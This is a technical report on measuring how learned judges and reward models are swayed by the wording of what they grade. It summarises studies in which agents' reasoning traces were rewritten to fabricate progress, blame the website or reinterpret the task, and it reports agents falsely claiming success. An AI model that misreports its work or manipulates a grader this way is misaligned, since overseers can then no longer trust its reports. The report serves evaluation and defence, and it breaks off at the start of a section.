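# Evaluating the robustness of learned judges and reward models: separating manipulation from accuracy

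## What does a judge's accuracy fail to show?

Learned judges and reward models are language models that score the work of other AI systems. Developers use them where no program can check the result, such as a chat reply, a summary, or a hotel booking that a web agent (a system that operates a website by clicking and typing) reports having made. Older automatic metrics compared a text with a reference answer, which works badly when many different answers are acceptable. A learned scorer takes the task and the response, with or without a reference answer, and returns a verdict or a number. However, the wording of a response can raise its score without making the underlying work any less wrong. The usual check on a scorer, its accuracy on labelled examples, can miss this completely.

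### What goes in and what comes out

A *judge* is a language model that grades another system's output. The simplest kind is a general-purpose model with written grading instructions and no special training. The judges in *Gaming the Judge* (2026), an experiment on web agents, receive the user's task, the agent's actions and written reasoning, and screenshots of the pages it visited. They return their own reasoning, followed by "success" or "failure". Other prompted judges receive two responses and pick the better one.

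A *reward model* is a model trained to return a number. An *outcome reward model* gives one number to a finished response, while a *process reward model* gives one to every step of a solution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formalises the difference for a response of H tokens (words or pieces of words) to a task x. The outcome reward is zero at every token except the last, where it is R(x, response). With a process reward model, each of the K steps receives its own reward, which depends on the task and on everything written up to the end of that step, and training maximises the expected sum of the K rewards. A correct answer that rests on faulty algebra may therefore score high with an outcome reward model and low with a process reward model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that telling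 right final answers from wrong ones and finding the faulty step are different properties that need separate measurements. Despite its name, an outcome reward model receives the complete response, including the reasoning, so the reasoning can affect a number that ought to depend on the answer.

Preference-trained reward models get their name from their training data. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and choose one. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the standard recipe: copy a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number S, and fit that number to the annotators' choices so that

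P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, predicts which response will win from the difference between their scores. A lead of 2 points means a predicted 88% chance of winning. Adding 5 to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, so no particular score marks a response as good enough. The scores are also estimates of what people chose, and people choose for many reasons. If annotators preferred the longer response more often than not, the model can learn to reward length instead of quality. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) suggest that reward models are especially prone to this because their training sets are usually small.

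Judges and reward models overlap. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a family of generative reward models, which write out a judgment before giving a preference. This report uses *scoring function* for both judges and reward models when the difference does not matter.

### Measuring systems and training them

Scoring functions are mainly used to evaluate answers and to supply rewards in training, and the same model can do both. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), one version of GPT-4o grades answers on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, and also supplies the training reward, which is 1 for an answer it marks correct and 0 for anything else. Although this judge has the reference answer in its prompt, the paper warns that less capable judges may pass very long wrong answers and so mislead the model in training. *Scaling Large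 Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* calls a test circular if the judge that supplied the training reward, or a closely related one, also does the final grading. It recommends an unrelated judge, a held-out set of human ratings or some checkable proxy.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds two further uses, filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Here too the score decides which text is kept. A blind spot causes an occasional wrong mark in a benchmark, but it does more harm in training, where every response that falls in it earns reward and the model learns to produce more of them. Pan and colleagues explain why reward models are vulnerable to this. A reward model learns from a finite set of texts, while the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. As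 the trained model changes, its writing moves further from anything in that set, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

### Accuracy and its parts

Let x be the task, r the *reasoning trace* (the written reasoning that accompanies an answer or an agent's actions) and a the *outcome* (the final answer or the state an agent leaves behind). Correctness y is 1 if the outcome is right and 0 if it is wrong, and it depends on x and a but not on r. The scoring function is S(x, r, a). For a pass/fail judge, S is 1 or 0. A threshold turns a numerical score into a verdict.

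The *true positive rate* (TPR), or recall, is the share of correct responses that the judge passes. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that it passes. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right. If p is the proportion of correct responses in the test set, then

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR).

The share of successful runs, p, depends on the test set, not on the judge. In *Gaming the Judge*, GPT-4o as a judge passed 92% of the successful runs and 29% of the failed ones. The published rates imply that about 55% of the 800 runs succeeded, which puts GPT-4o's accuracy at 82%. With the same two pass rates, its accuracy would be 75% if only 20% of the runs had succeeded and about 90% if 90% had.

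A single summary number also hides which mistakes a judge makes. The nine judges in that experiment had F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.88 on unedited traces, but their false positive rates ranged from 6% to 42%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and precision is the share of passed responses that are correct.) Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.86, yet Claude passed 16% of the failures and GLM passed 31%. Judges with similar F1 scores also differed in their susceptibility to manipulation once the experimenters rewrote the traces.

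### The manipulation effect

Write r′ for an altered trace. The *manipulation effect* is the mean of

S(x, r′, a) − S(x, r, a),

taken separately over responses with incorrect outcomes (call it M₀) and correct outcomes (M₁). For a pass/fail judge, M₀ is the change in the false positive rate and M₁ the change in the true positive rate.

In a hypothetical example, two judges grade the same 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, and each gets 85 verdicts right. Someone then embellishes the traces of the 50 wrong answers without changing the answers, and runs both judges again.

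| Judge | Traces of wrong answers | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | original | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 85% |
| A | embellished | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 85% |
| B | original | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 85% |
| B | embellished | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 65% |

Before the edit, Judges A and B have the same accuracy and the same two error rates, so no statistic computed from those rates could distinguish them. But M₀ is zero for Judge A and +0.40 for Judge B.

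*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgment errors from judgment biases. A *judgment error* is a misestimate of quality caused by missing knowledge or weak reasoning. A *judgment bias* is a systematic shift in the verdict when something irrelevant to the task changes but the quality does not. Judge B's twenty extra passes are bias. The ten wrong answers that both judges passed from the start look like errors, though some may have passed because the original trace was already persuasively worded. The manipulation effect doesn't capture that persuasion because it measures only the change from the original trace.

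It may seem enough to rerun the accuracy test on edited responses and look for a drop. It isn't, because

change in accuracy = p × M₁ − (1 − p) × M₀.

Suppose a test set holds 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and somebody embellishes all 100 traces. A judge that used to pass 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones now passes 100% and 60%. Its false positive rate has tripled, but its accuracy is still 88% because the eight additional right answers it passes offset the eight additional wrong ones. The effect of embellishment therefore has to be measured separately for right and wrong answers.

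Accuracy is an average over the responses in a test set. If the models that produced those responses were not optimized to score well with this judge, failed responses embellished to look successful will be rare and will barely affect the average. They may no longer be rare once the judge's scores are used as a training reward.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers suspected that accuracy on held-out data overstates a model's ability before learned judges existed. To address this, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method adapted from software testing. Its *invariance tests* make edits that should not change the output. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should not change the tweet's sentiment, but Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed 20.8% of such tests. Its *directional expectation tests* make edits that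 should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make it more positive, but after additions like this, Google's score rose by more than the permitted 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

CheckList contains a real counterpart to the two invented judges. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on spotting duplicate questions, and their ordinary accuracies were 91.1% and 91.3%. They also tested the models on pairs that differ in one word, such as a question about somebody's life before becoming an agent and the same question about life after. BERT failed on all of these pairs, while RoBERTa failed on none.

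In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) tested models with small edits that usually do change the right answer, such as changing two dogs to three in a picture caption, which makes a true caption false. They built these *contrast sets* for ten datasets, and model performance fell by up to 25%. They traced the problem to systematic gaps in the test data. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear where one sentence follows from the other, so a model can score well by spotting those words. The training and test data share the gap, so using this shortcut never lowers a model's score in ordinary testing. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can reveal a fault but cannot certify that there is none, since nobody can label every input near a given example.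 Tests for manipulation have the same limit, so a judge with M₀ = 0 under five kinds of rewriting may still be manipulated by a sixth.

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first general benchmark for reward models. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, and the model gets the item right if it scores the chosen one higher. Guessing gives 50%, and the best open model in the paper reached 89.0. This *ranking accuracy* needs no threshold, which suits preference-trained models, but it is still an average over fixed pairs. Wu and colleagues noticed that in the maths items the correct solution always put its answer in a typeset box and the incorrect one always put it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce ranking accuracy from over 95% to 73%. They tried 28 transformations on seven classifier-type reward models, and the model that led on the original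 items lost first place after 18 of them. The benchmark may therefore have overstated how good the models were and ranked the wrong one first.

RewardBench 2 made the task harder by including only one correct response among four, and leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench. But a harder test does not necessarily test for manipulation, and other benchmarks have since tried to control style directly.

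### Three problems for any design

*The outcome has to stay fixed.* Suppose confident traces earn higher scores than hesitant ones in a set of agent logs. This is weak evidence that the confident tone raised the scores, because agents may write confidently when the task is going well. Telling one agent to sound confident and another to report its troubles plainly is a better test, but an instruction about style can change what the agent does next, as *Gaming the Judge* acknowledges about its own pilot study. A clean comparison needs the same a, and so the same outcome y, under both r and r′.

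*The edit should change only what the experimenter meant to change.* Another language model often writes the edited response, r′. When asked for a more confident tone, it may also make the text longer, tidy the layout or drop an admission that a page never loaded. Zhou and colleagues list length, formatting and assertiveness as separate biases among their twelve, and a careless rewrite can introduce all three. M₀ then measures the combined effect of these changes and does not isolate the effect of confidence.

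*The experimenter has to know whether the score should have changed.* Counting every shift as a fault is fair only when the correct score stays the same. A judge checking whether a hotel room is booked for the correct night should give the same score however the agent describes the booking. But a process reward model scores the reasoning itself, so its score should fall if the rewrite inserts a false step. Other cases are less clear. Wu and colleagues observe that putting quotation marks around a response preserves its meaning but could justify a slightly lower mark for style. They therefore make the same kind of edit to both responses in a pair and check only whether the ranking stays the same. This avoids deciding what the correct score would be, but it misses any shift that both responses share. Some of their edits barely reduced ranking accuracy but drastically changed the raw rewards,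 which they expect could make training unstable.

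## How can the outcome be held fixed while the reasoning varies?

An experimenter can vary the reasoning by telling agents to reason in different styles, by rewriting their reasoning after they finish, or by rewriting it for both successful and failed runs. Each design gives stronger evidence than the one before. *Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) used the first two and is the most comprehensive test so far of whether an agent's written reasoning can lead a judge to pass failed work.

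### Telling agents how to reason

The pilot study in *Gaming the Judge* ran two web agents, both built on GPT-5-mini, on 50 booking, shopping and navigation tasks. One agent was told to describe plainly whatever went wrong, and the other to sound confident and treat any problem as minor. Their true success rates were nearly identical, but the confident agent's judged success rate was well above the plain agent's. It exceeded the confident agent's true rate by 19.6 percentage points with GLM-4.1V as the judge and by 22.9 points with GPT-4o.

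Those two figures probably overstate what the tone achieved, because a judge can overrate an agent without any manipulation:

judged success − true success = (1 − p) × FPR − p × (1 − TPR).

GPT-4o passed 92% of successes and 29% of failures when the traces were unedited. At those rates, if half of the runs succeeded, the judged success rate would exceed the true rate by about 10 points. The difference between the two agents' judged rates is therefore a better estimate of the effect than the difference between the judged and true rates.

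A more serious problem is that the agents may have acted differently. A confident agent that treats a missing button as a minor problem may continue where the other would turn back. Even if both succeed on 20 of the 50 tasks, the confident agent's failures may look more like successes in the screenshots.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) measured how closely actions can follow written reasoning. The experimenters built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a log file was locked, then gave the agent the reasoning written for the other version. With reasoning meant for an unlocked file, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Neither agent moved a locked file with its own reasoning. An instruction that changes how an agent reasons can therefore also change what it does.

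### Rewriting the traces afterwards

The main study avoids this by leaving the agents unchanged and rewriting their reasoning after a run has ended. It describes a run as K steps, each with an observation oᵢ (such as a screenshot), a piece of reasoning cᵢ and an action aᵢ. A language model rewrites each cᵢ but leaves every oᵢ and aᵢ as it was, so the outcome cannot change and nobody has to label the run again.

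Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each trace once for each type of manipulation. Every new thought had to fit the action at that step and could use nothing from later steps. If the verdict then changes, the new text is the likely cause, though ordinary variation between a judge's verdicts could also explain it. Even then, the intended feature of the text may not be responsible, since a rewrite can alter other features too.

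In one task, the agent had to find a hot-spring package in Beppu with check-in on 30 March, but it clicked 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, marked the run as a failure and gave the date error as the reason. When given a rewritten trace in which the agent said it had selected 30 March, the same judge passed the run, even though the action list still included the click on 31 March.

This design requires an outcome that can be clearly separated from the text around it. A web agent's clicks and the resulting pages are separate from its commentary, and a checkable final answer to a maths problem is separate from the working. In an essay or a chat reply, the text is itself the outcome, so rewriting it may change how good the work is.

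### Crossing correctness with reasoning form

Rewriting only the failed runs leaves a question open. If a judge passes 20 more failures in every hundred, it may have become worse at telling success from failure, or it may simply pass more of everything. To find out, the experimenter has to make the same kind of edit to successful runs. A crossed design does this, with correct and incorrect outcomes on one axis and plain and embellished reasoning on the other. The pass rates here are invented:

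| Outcome | Plain reasoning | Embellished reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 88% | +8 points |
| Incorrect | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| Gap between them | 60 points | 48 points | −12 points |

Embellishment raises the pass rate by M₁ = 8 points for correct outcomes and M₀ = 20 points for incorrect ones, so the gap between the two pass rates shrinks by M₀ − M₁ = 12 points. With 100 runs of each outcome, the judge originally passes 100 runs, of which 80 succeeded. After the edit, it passes 128, of which 88 succeeded. The share of passed runs that succeeded therefore falls from 80% to 69%.

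If the correct runs had gone from 80% to 100% instead, the gap would have stayed at 60 points, and the judge would look more lenient but no worse at telling correct runs from incorrect ones. The incorrect row would be the same in both cases, so that row alone can't show which one occurred. The gap is only a first indication, because a change in threshold can also widen or narrow it.

Every run should appear in both columns, so that each comparison along a row is between two versions of the same run. The rows are harder to match, since a run either succeeded or failed, and the successful runs may come from easier tasks. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of judges across languages and agent tasks, uses a method that could help. It takes an agent trajectory known to be correct and either damages it, for example by substituting the wrong tool, or only pads it with redundant steps. Damaged versions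 could fill the incorrect row for the same tasks, and padding could supply a second column. Damage that may leave the outcome correct, such as dropping an intermediate reasoning step, would be unsuitable.

*Gaming the Judge* reports pass rates for three of the four cells: failed runs with original traces, failed runs with rewritten traces, and successful runs with original traces. It doesn't report how rewriting changed the verdicts on successful runs, so it measures M₀ and leaves M₁ unknown.

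### Results for nine judges

The 800 trajectories covered 659 tasks, in categories such as shopping, lodging and news. The experimenters took 300 trajectories and their labels from AgentRewardBench, an existing collection for testing judges of web agents. They produced the other 500 by running agents based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama-405B, and labeled those trajectories with GPT-5. The published error rates are consistent with 440 successes and 360 failures, so the manipulation effects were measured on about 360 failed runs.

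The study uses three measures of manipulation:

- flip rate = the probability that the judge passes the rewritten version, given that it failed the original
- absolute change = FPR with rewritten traces − FPR with original traces
- relative change = absolute change ÷ FPR with original traces

M₀ is the absolute change. Traces with fabricated progress produced the largest increases, 20 to 30 percentage points on GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Confident wording without new claims typically added 5 to 10 points. The paper's abstract reports a relative increase of "up to 90%". GPT-4o went from passing 29% of the failed runs to passing about 56%.

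The choice of measure can alter the ranking of judges, as this comparison shows. The counts in the last column assume 360 failed runs.

| Judge | Type of rewrite | FPR before | FPR after | Absolute change | Relative change | Extra failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | blaming the website | 6.4% | 13.9% | +7.5 points | +117% | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | blaming the website | 15.6% | 23.4% | +7.8 points | +50% | 28 |
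| GPT-4o | fabricated progress | 29.2% | 56.5% | +27.3 points | +94% | 98 |

Rewriting produced almost the same number of extra passes with o4-mini as with Claude Sonnet 4, and far fewer than with GPT-4o. The relative increase for o4-mini was nevertheless more than twice Claude's and larger than GPT-4o's, because o4-mini passed so few failures to begin with. Absolute change is the better guide to how many failed runs will be passed, while relative change is useful for estimating how much existing false passes will multiply.

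*Context Over Content* tested whether judges soften their verdicts when told that low scores will lead to a model's retraining or decommissioning. The largest effect was a 9.8-point drop in the detection of unsafe content, a relative decrease of 30%.

The flip rate counts only changes from fail to pass. Some verdicts move the other way, and the absolute change is what remains after subtracting them:

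M₀ = (1 − FPR) × flip rate − FPR × reverse flip rate,

where the reverse flip rate is the share of originally passed failures that the judge fails after the rewrite. For GPT-4o under fabricated progress, the flip rate was 41.8%. If the experimenters counted it over failed runs only, about 30 points' worth of verdicts moved to a pass and about 2 points' worth moved back.

This matters for a further experiment, which gave GPT-4o written captions instead of screenshots to test whether fabricated progress succeeds only because the judge reads images poorly. With captions, the absolute change was 17.5 points instead of 27.3, so poor vision is not the whole explanation. But the flip rate was still 32.7%, and the same arithmetic implies that about 25% of verdicts changed to a pass and nearly 8% changed from a pass to a fail. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from additional changes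 to a fail, some of which may be noise, and less of it from resistance to false claims.

### Style edits and false claims

The five types of rewrite fall into two groups. Two change only the style:

- *Competence boosting* makes the agent sound confident and decisive.
- *Reflective reasoning* makes it sound slow and careful, with visible deliberation.

The other three change what the trace claims about the task or the website:

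- *Progress fabrication* reports steps or results that never happened.
- *Environment blaming* invents faults in the website to excuse the agent's behaviour.
- *Task reinterpretation* redescribes the goal so that the agent's actions appear to meet it.

Style edits test whether a judge can ignore irrelevant changes, which it could do without looking at a single screenshot. An effect of 5 to 10 points is therefore a clear fault, provided the edits added no claims.

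A false claim tests whether the judge checks what it reads. "The breakfast filter is on" is relevant to the task and would be good evidence if it were true. Honest agents make such statements too, so the judge should not ignore them all. It has to compare each statement with the actions and screenshots, which works only if they show the relevant fact. In the Beppu case, the judge's input included the click on the wrong date. If no screenshot had shown the date, accepting the agent's account might have been reasonable, and the fault would lie with whoever chose the judge's inputs.

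Task reinterpretation fits neither description well. The paper classes it with the content edits, although the instructions for it forbade any fabrication. In one run, the agent had to list cruises through the Suez Canal and found none. The rewritten trace presented the failed search as a thorough check that the site offered no such cruises. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the run on the grounds that establishing their absence was a valid result. The mistake was about what the user had asked for, so the judge could have made it even if it had read every screenshot correctly.

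The distinction also affects the crossed design. Confident wording means much the same in successful and failed runs, but a claim of progress that is false in a failed run may well be true in a successful one. The truth of the claims would then vary along with the outcome. To test both rows fairly, an experimenter would have to add equally false claims to the successful runs, such as a claim about an intermediate step that never happened on the way to a correct booking.

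### Warnings, rubrics and more computation

The simplest defence in *Gaming the Judge* is to instruct the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly and to rely on actions and screenshots. When the reasoning contained fabricated claims of progress, this instruction reduced the rise in false positives from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o. It helped Pixtral-12B little, reducing the rise from 36 to 32. Rubrics, in which the judge first lists what a successful run must do, also helped some judges, but less consistently.

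The experimenters then gave judges more computation. One method samples several independent verdicts and takes the majority. With GPT-4o, going from 4 verdicts to 32 reduced the effect of fabricated progress from about 93% to 84%. The paper describes part of this reduction in points, but the figures must be relative, because GPT-4o already passed 29% of the failures and so could rise by at most 71 points. On the original baseline, they correspond to a drop from about 27 points to about 24.5, a small improvement for eight times as many verdicts. The same increase in sampling reduced the effect of confident wording proportionally more, from about 23% to 15%.

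The other method lets one judge reason for longer. Raising Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens cut the effect of fabricated progress from about 36% to 22%. These figures are probably relative too. The benefit against confident wording faded above 8,000 tokens.

The stronger defences cut the flip rate by up to 30–40% in relative terms, but they also lowered recall on successful runs by 10 to 20 points. The paper concludes that the defences mainly make judges stricter. That is plausible, although either a higher threshold or a real change in discrimination could cause some loss of recall.

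Removing the reasoning traces takes away the text that an agent could manipulate, but it also lowered recall by up to 13 points (for o4-mini) and barely improved precision. If the test used all 440 successful runs, o4-mini wrongly failed about 57 more of them. Blaming the website had led the same judge to pass only 27 extra runs. For o4-mini, removing the traces would therefore do more harm than good unless manipulation were common or false passes were much worse than false failures.

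The experimenters take the loss of recall as a sign that traces carry valuable information. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which predicts agents' success from numerical representations of their runs, suggests a different reading. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. On 37 customer-service tasks, the reasoning alone supported an AUROC of up to 0.886. The actions and observations together supported up to about 0.91, and adding the reasoning left that essentially unchanged, so the useful information was apparently present in both. Judges may need the trace because it explains the actions in an accessible form. If so, a neutral summary by another model might preserve recall without showing the judge the agent's own account. The evidence comes from one agent model on one benchmark, so this is only a possibility.

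### Newer judges

All nine judges date from 2024 or 2025, and there appears to be no published repeat of the full experiment on 2026 models. The closest test of rewriting, in Advani's (2026) *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, is small. It used tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which success depends on the final state of a database, so the agent's closing message can change without affecting the outcome. Advani took 50 failed runs in which the agent had admitted failure, then used GPT-4o to rewrite only the closing message as a confident report of success. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed its verdict on 11 (24%) of the 45 runs with explicit markers of failure. Advani describes the new messages as confident in style, but they also claim that refunds have gone through, so they belong with the false claims.

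Agents often produce incorrect work with embellished reasoning, the bottom right cell of the crossed design, on their own. Among 1,730 failures by eight model families on the benchmark, Advani classed 36% as false claims of success, ranging from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Hiding the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC for separating these false successes from real ones only from 0.576 to 0.640. The judge was still not much better than guessing, so the persuasive closing message explains only part of its failure.

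*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. These judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to check an agent's work. The experimenters left the whole trajectory unchanged, including its reasoning, and added a one-sentence note to the judge's instructions. The note falsely stated that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite of the verdict the judge had given without the note. Each judge assessed each run three times with the note and three times without it, and the experimenters used the majority verdict from each set of three. Across five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

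This holds the outcome fixed even more firmly than trace rewriting does, but it measures deference to an outside authority. Claims inside a trace may have less effect. When Brown and colleagues moved the sentence into the middle of the trajectory, as if the agent had written it, it had roughly half as much influence. They also found that a note naming an expert but asserting nothing had about the same effect as an unrelated sentence of equal length, so most of the influence came from the claim itself.

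Giving a judge tools to check claims doesn't always prevent false claims from misleading it. In 67–75% of the harmful flips by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and written down the right conclusion before siding with the note. (A panel of three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself, classified the flips.) The Claude judges also flipped more often in runs where they investigated for longer, but the longer investigation may not be the cause, because difficult cases may both take longer and leave more room for doubt.

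With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, a one-line warning reduced harmful flips from 18% to 5% of initially correct verdicts, but it also reduced helpful flips, in which a true note corrected a mistaken verdict, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues consider even this result optimistic because they wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

Their experiment also tested whether a false note can make judges fail correct work, which *Gaming the Judge* did not test. On four of the five datasets, this was easier than making them pass flawed work. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repairs with executable tests. A test that only rewrites failed runs to look successful would miss the more common of these two errors.

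## How can a rewrite's unintended changes be removed?

In most of these experiments, a language model writes the altered text, and language models rarely change only what the instructions ask them to. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it is asked to do. If it makes a misspelled review sound more positive and the score goes up, the cause may be the sentiment, the spelling, or both. An *off-target change* is a change to anything other than the attribute the experimenter meant to alter.

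Published tests of judges contain unintended changes. *VoirDire* (2026), which combines the scores of several judges, reuses answers that GPT-4 rewrote to add formatting or references, but the rewrites can also rephrase or expand the answers. Confirming that the target attribute changed doesn't show how much else changed. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), models edited a text so that their own answer about it would change. On one dataset, three models succeeded in 89% to 100% of cases, yet the normalized edit distance, a measure of how much text they altered, ranged from 14 to 61. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a worse failure, in which an edit to the sentiment about one feature of a product also changed the product's price or identity.

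### The effect to estimate

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the goal in the terms of causal inference. Let W be 1 for a response that has the attribute, such as a confident tone, and 0 for a response that lacks it. Imagine two versions of each response, identical in everything except W, with scores S(1) and S(0). Then:

- the *average treatment effect* (ATE) is the mean of S(1) − S(0) over all responses;
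- the *average treatment effect on the treated* (ATT) is the same mean over responses that already have the attribute;
- the *average treatment effect on the untreated* (ATU) is the same mean over responses that lack it.

The ATE is the average of the ATT and the ATU, weighted by the share of responses in each group. The ATT and ATU can differ considerably, so an experimenter has to choose the one that fits the question. The manipulation effect M₀ is the ATU of embellishment among responses with incorrect outcomes, if those responses start out plain.

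Only one of the two versions exists, so the experimenter has to approximate the other. *Naive comparison* skips this step and subtracts the average score of responses without the attribute from the average score of responses with it. The result therefore also includes the effects of anything correlated with the attribute. If the negative reviews in a collection contain more typos, a reward model that penalises typos but ignores sentiment will still appear to favour positive reviews.

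In a *single rewrite*, a language model reverses the attribute in each response, and the original is compared with the new version. The topic and most of the content stay the same, but any unintended change also counts towards the estimate.

Reber and colleagues propose a *double rewrite*, in which the language model reverses the attribute and then reverses it again in its own output. The attribute's estimated effect is the score of the rewrite with the attribute minus the score of the rewrite without it. The original text's score is not used. GPT-4o has corrected the typos in both rewrites, so the correction is no longer a difference between the texts being compared.

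In one published example, the text is a movie review full of typos, and the attribute is whether the review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score.

| Version | Opening | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It" (vowel) | many | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | "Great" (consonant) | none | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | "It" (vowel) | none | −5.6 |

The single rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the review's score by two points. The double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

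### Why the errors cancel

The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o is no more likely to fix typos when it adds a vowel than when it removes one. The second is that the score is a sum,

S = g(W, fixed content) + h(off-target features),

where the fixed content is whatever the rewriter leaves alone. The effect of a typo on the score must therefore be the same with and without the attribute.

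Take a response that has the attribute. The first rewrite scores g(0) + h′ and the second g(1) + h″, so the difference is

g(1) − g(0) + (h″ − h′).

By the first assumption, h′ and h″ have the same average, so the bracket averages to zero over many responses. This leaves g(1) − g(0), the difference between the two ideal versions, whose off-target features are identical. With a single rewrite, the estimate would also include the difference between h for the original and the average h after rewriting, and more data would not remove it. Reber and colleagues prove that their estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are unbiased under these assumptions. They present the proof only to show that imperfect rewrites can work in some circumstances.

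Strictly, the first assumption also requires one pass to make all the off-target changes the rewriter will make. Suppose that typos lower a review's score by 2 points and each pass removes half the remaining penalty. The original loses 2.0 points, the first rewrite 1.0 and the second 0.5. For a review that starts with a vowel, the double rewrite gives an estimated effect of +0.5 when the true effect is 0. The single rewrite gives −1.0, a larger error.

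The error from a single rewrite has opposite signs in the two groups, because the original text has the attribute in one group and lacks it in the other. In a balanced dataset with equally many typos on both sides, the errors cancel in the ATE. They don't cancel when an experimenter rewrites in only one direction, as *Gaming the Judge* did with its failed runs. An effect of 5 to 10 points from confident wording is small enough that the rewriter's general tidying could explain part of it.

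The double rewrite doesn't cancel an off-target change that the first rewrite makes and the second reverses, as a sample from Reber and colleagues' data shows. The text listed what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" do, and the attribute was positive sentiment. GPT-4o made the text negative by changing this to "unable to", and the score from the reward model ArmoRM fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite made the claim positive again, and the score returned to 0.109. The double rewrite counts the whole difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites as the effect of sentiment, although the first rewrite had also made the answer wrong.

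### Tests with a known answer

To check the method, Reber and colleagues planted correlations in real text. They first added typos only to IMDB movie reviews that start with a vowel and scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. As the share of misspelled words rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output should not depend on length. Across datasets built from more than 9,000 reviews, the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to 0% among negative ones. The naive estimate of length's effect rose with this correlation. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew. A third test measured the effect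 of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores. The true effect was unknown, but it should have stayed constant as helpful answers became more complex. The naive estimate rose, and the double-rewrite estimate was again steadier than the single-rewrite one.

The typo test suits the method unusually well. GPT-4o removes typos almost completely in one pass, and there is no reason to expect how much typos lower the score to depend on the first letter of a review. Confident tone and hedged claims are harder to separate, so success with typos is only weak evidence that the method would isolate tone in an agent's trace.

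### Length effects on real reward models

On real reward models, the corrected effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than the naive ones. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. NCSOFT designed its reward model to remove several biases from FsfairX, including a preference for length. The model improved less on the corrected measure than on the naive one, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

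The paper prints ArmoRM scores for eight randomly sampled answers from ELI5, a set of questions with plain-language explanations. With a single rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. With the correction, a double rewrite, the longer version scores higher in five, and its average lead is 0.002. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect, but they show that much of an apparent preference for length can come from the rewriting.

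However, the corrected estimate measures only a bias towards length itself. When GPT-4o shortens a long answer, it drops information that it can't recover when it lengthens the answer again, so it has to pad. The double rewrite therefore compares a short answer with a padded one, which is the right comparison for measuring that bias. But longer answers in ordinary use often contain more information, and a reward model may be right to prefer them.

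### Where double rewriting fails on reasoning

There appears to be no published test of double rewriting on reasoning traces, but its assumptions indicate where it would fail.

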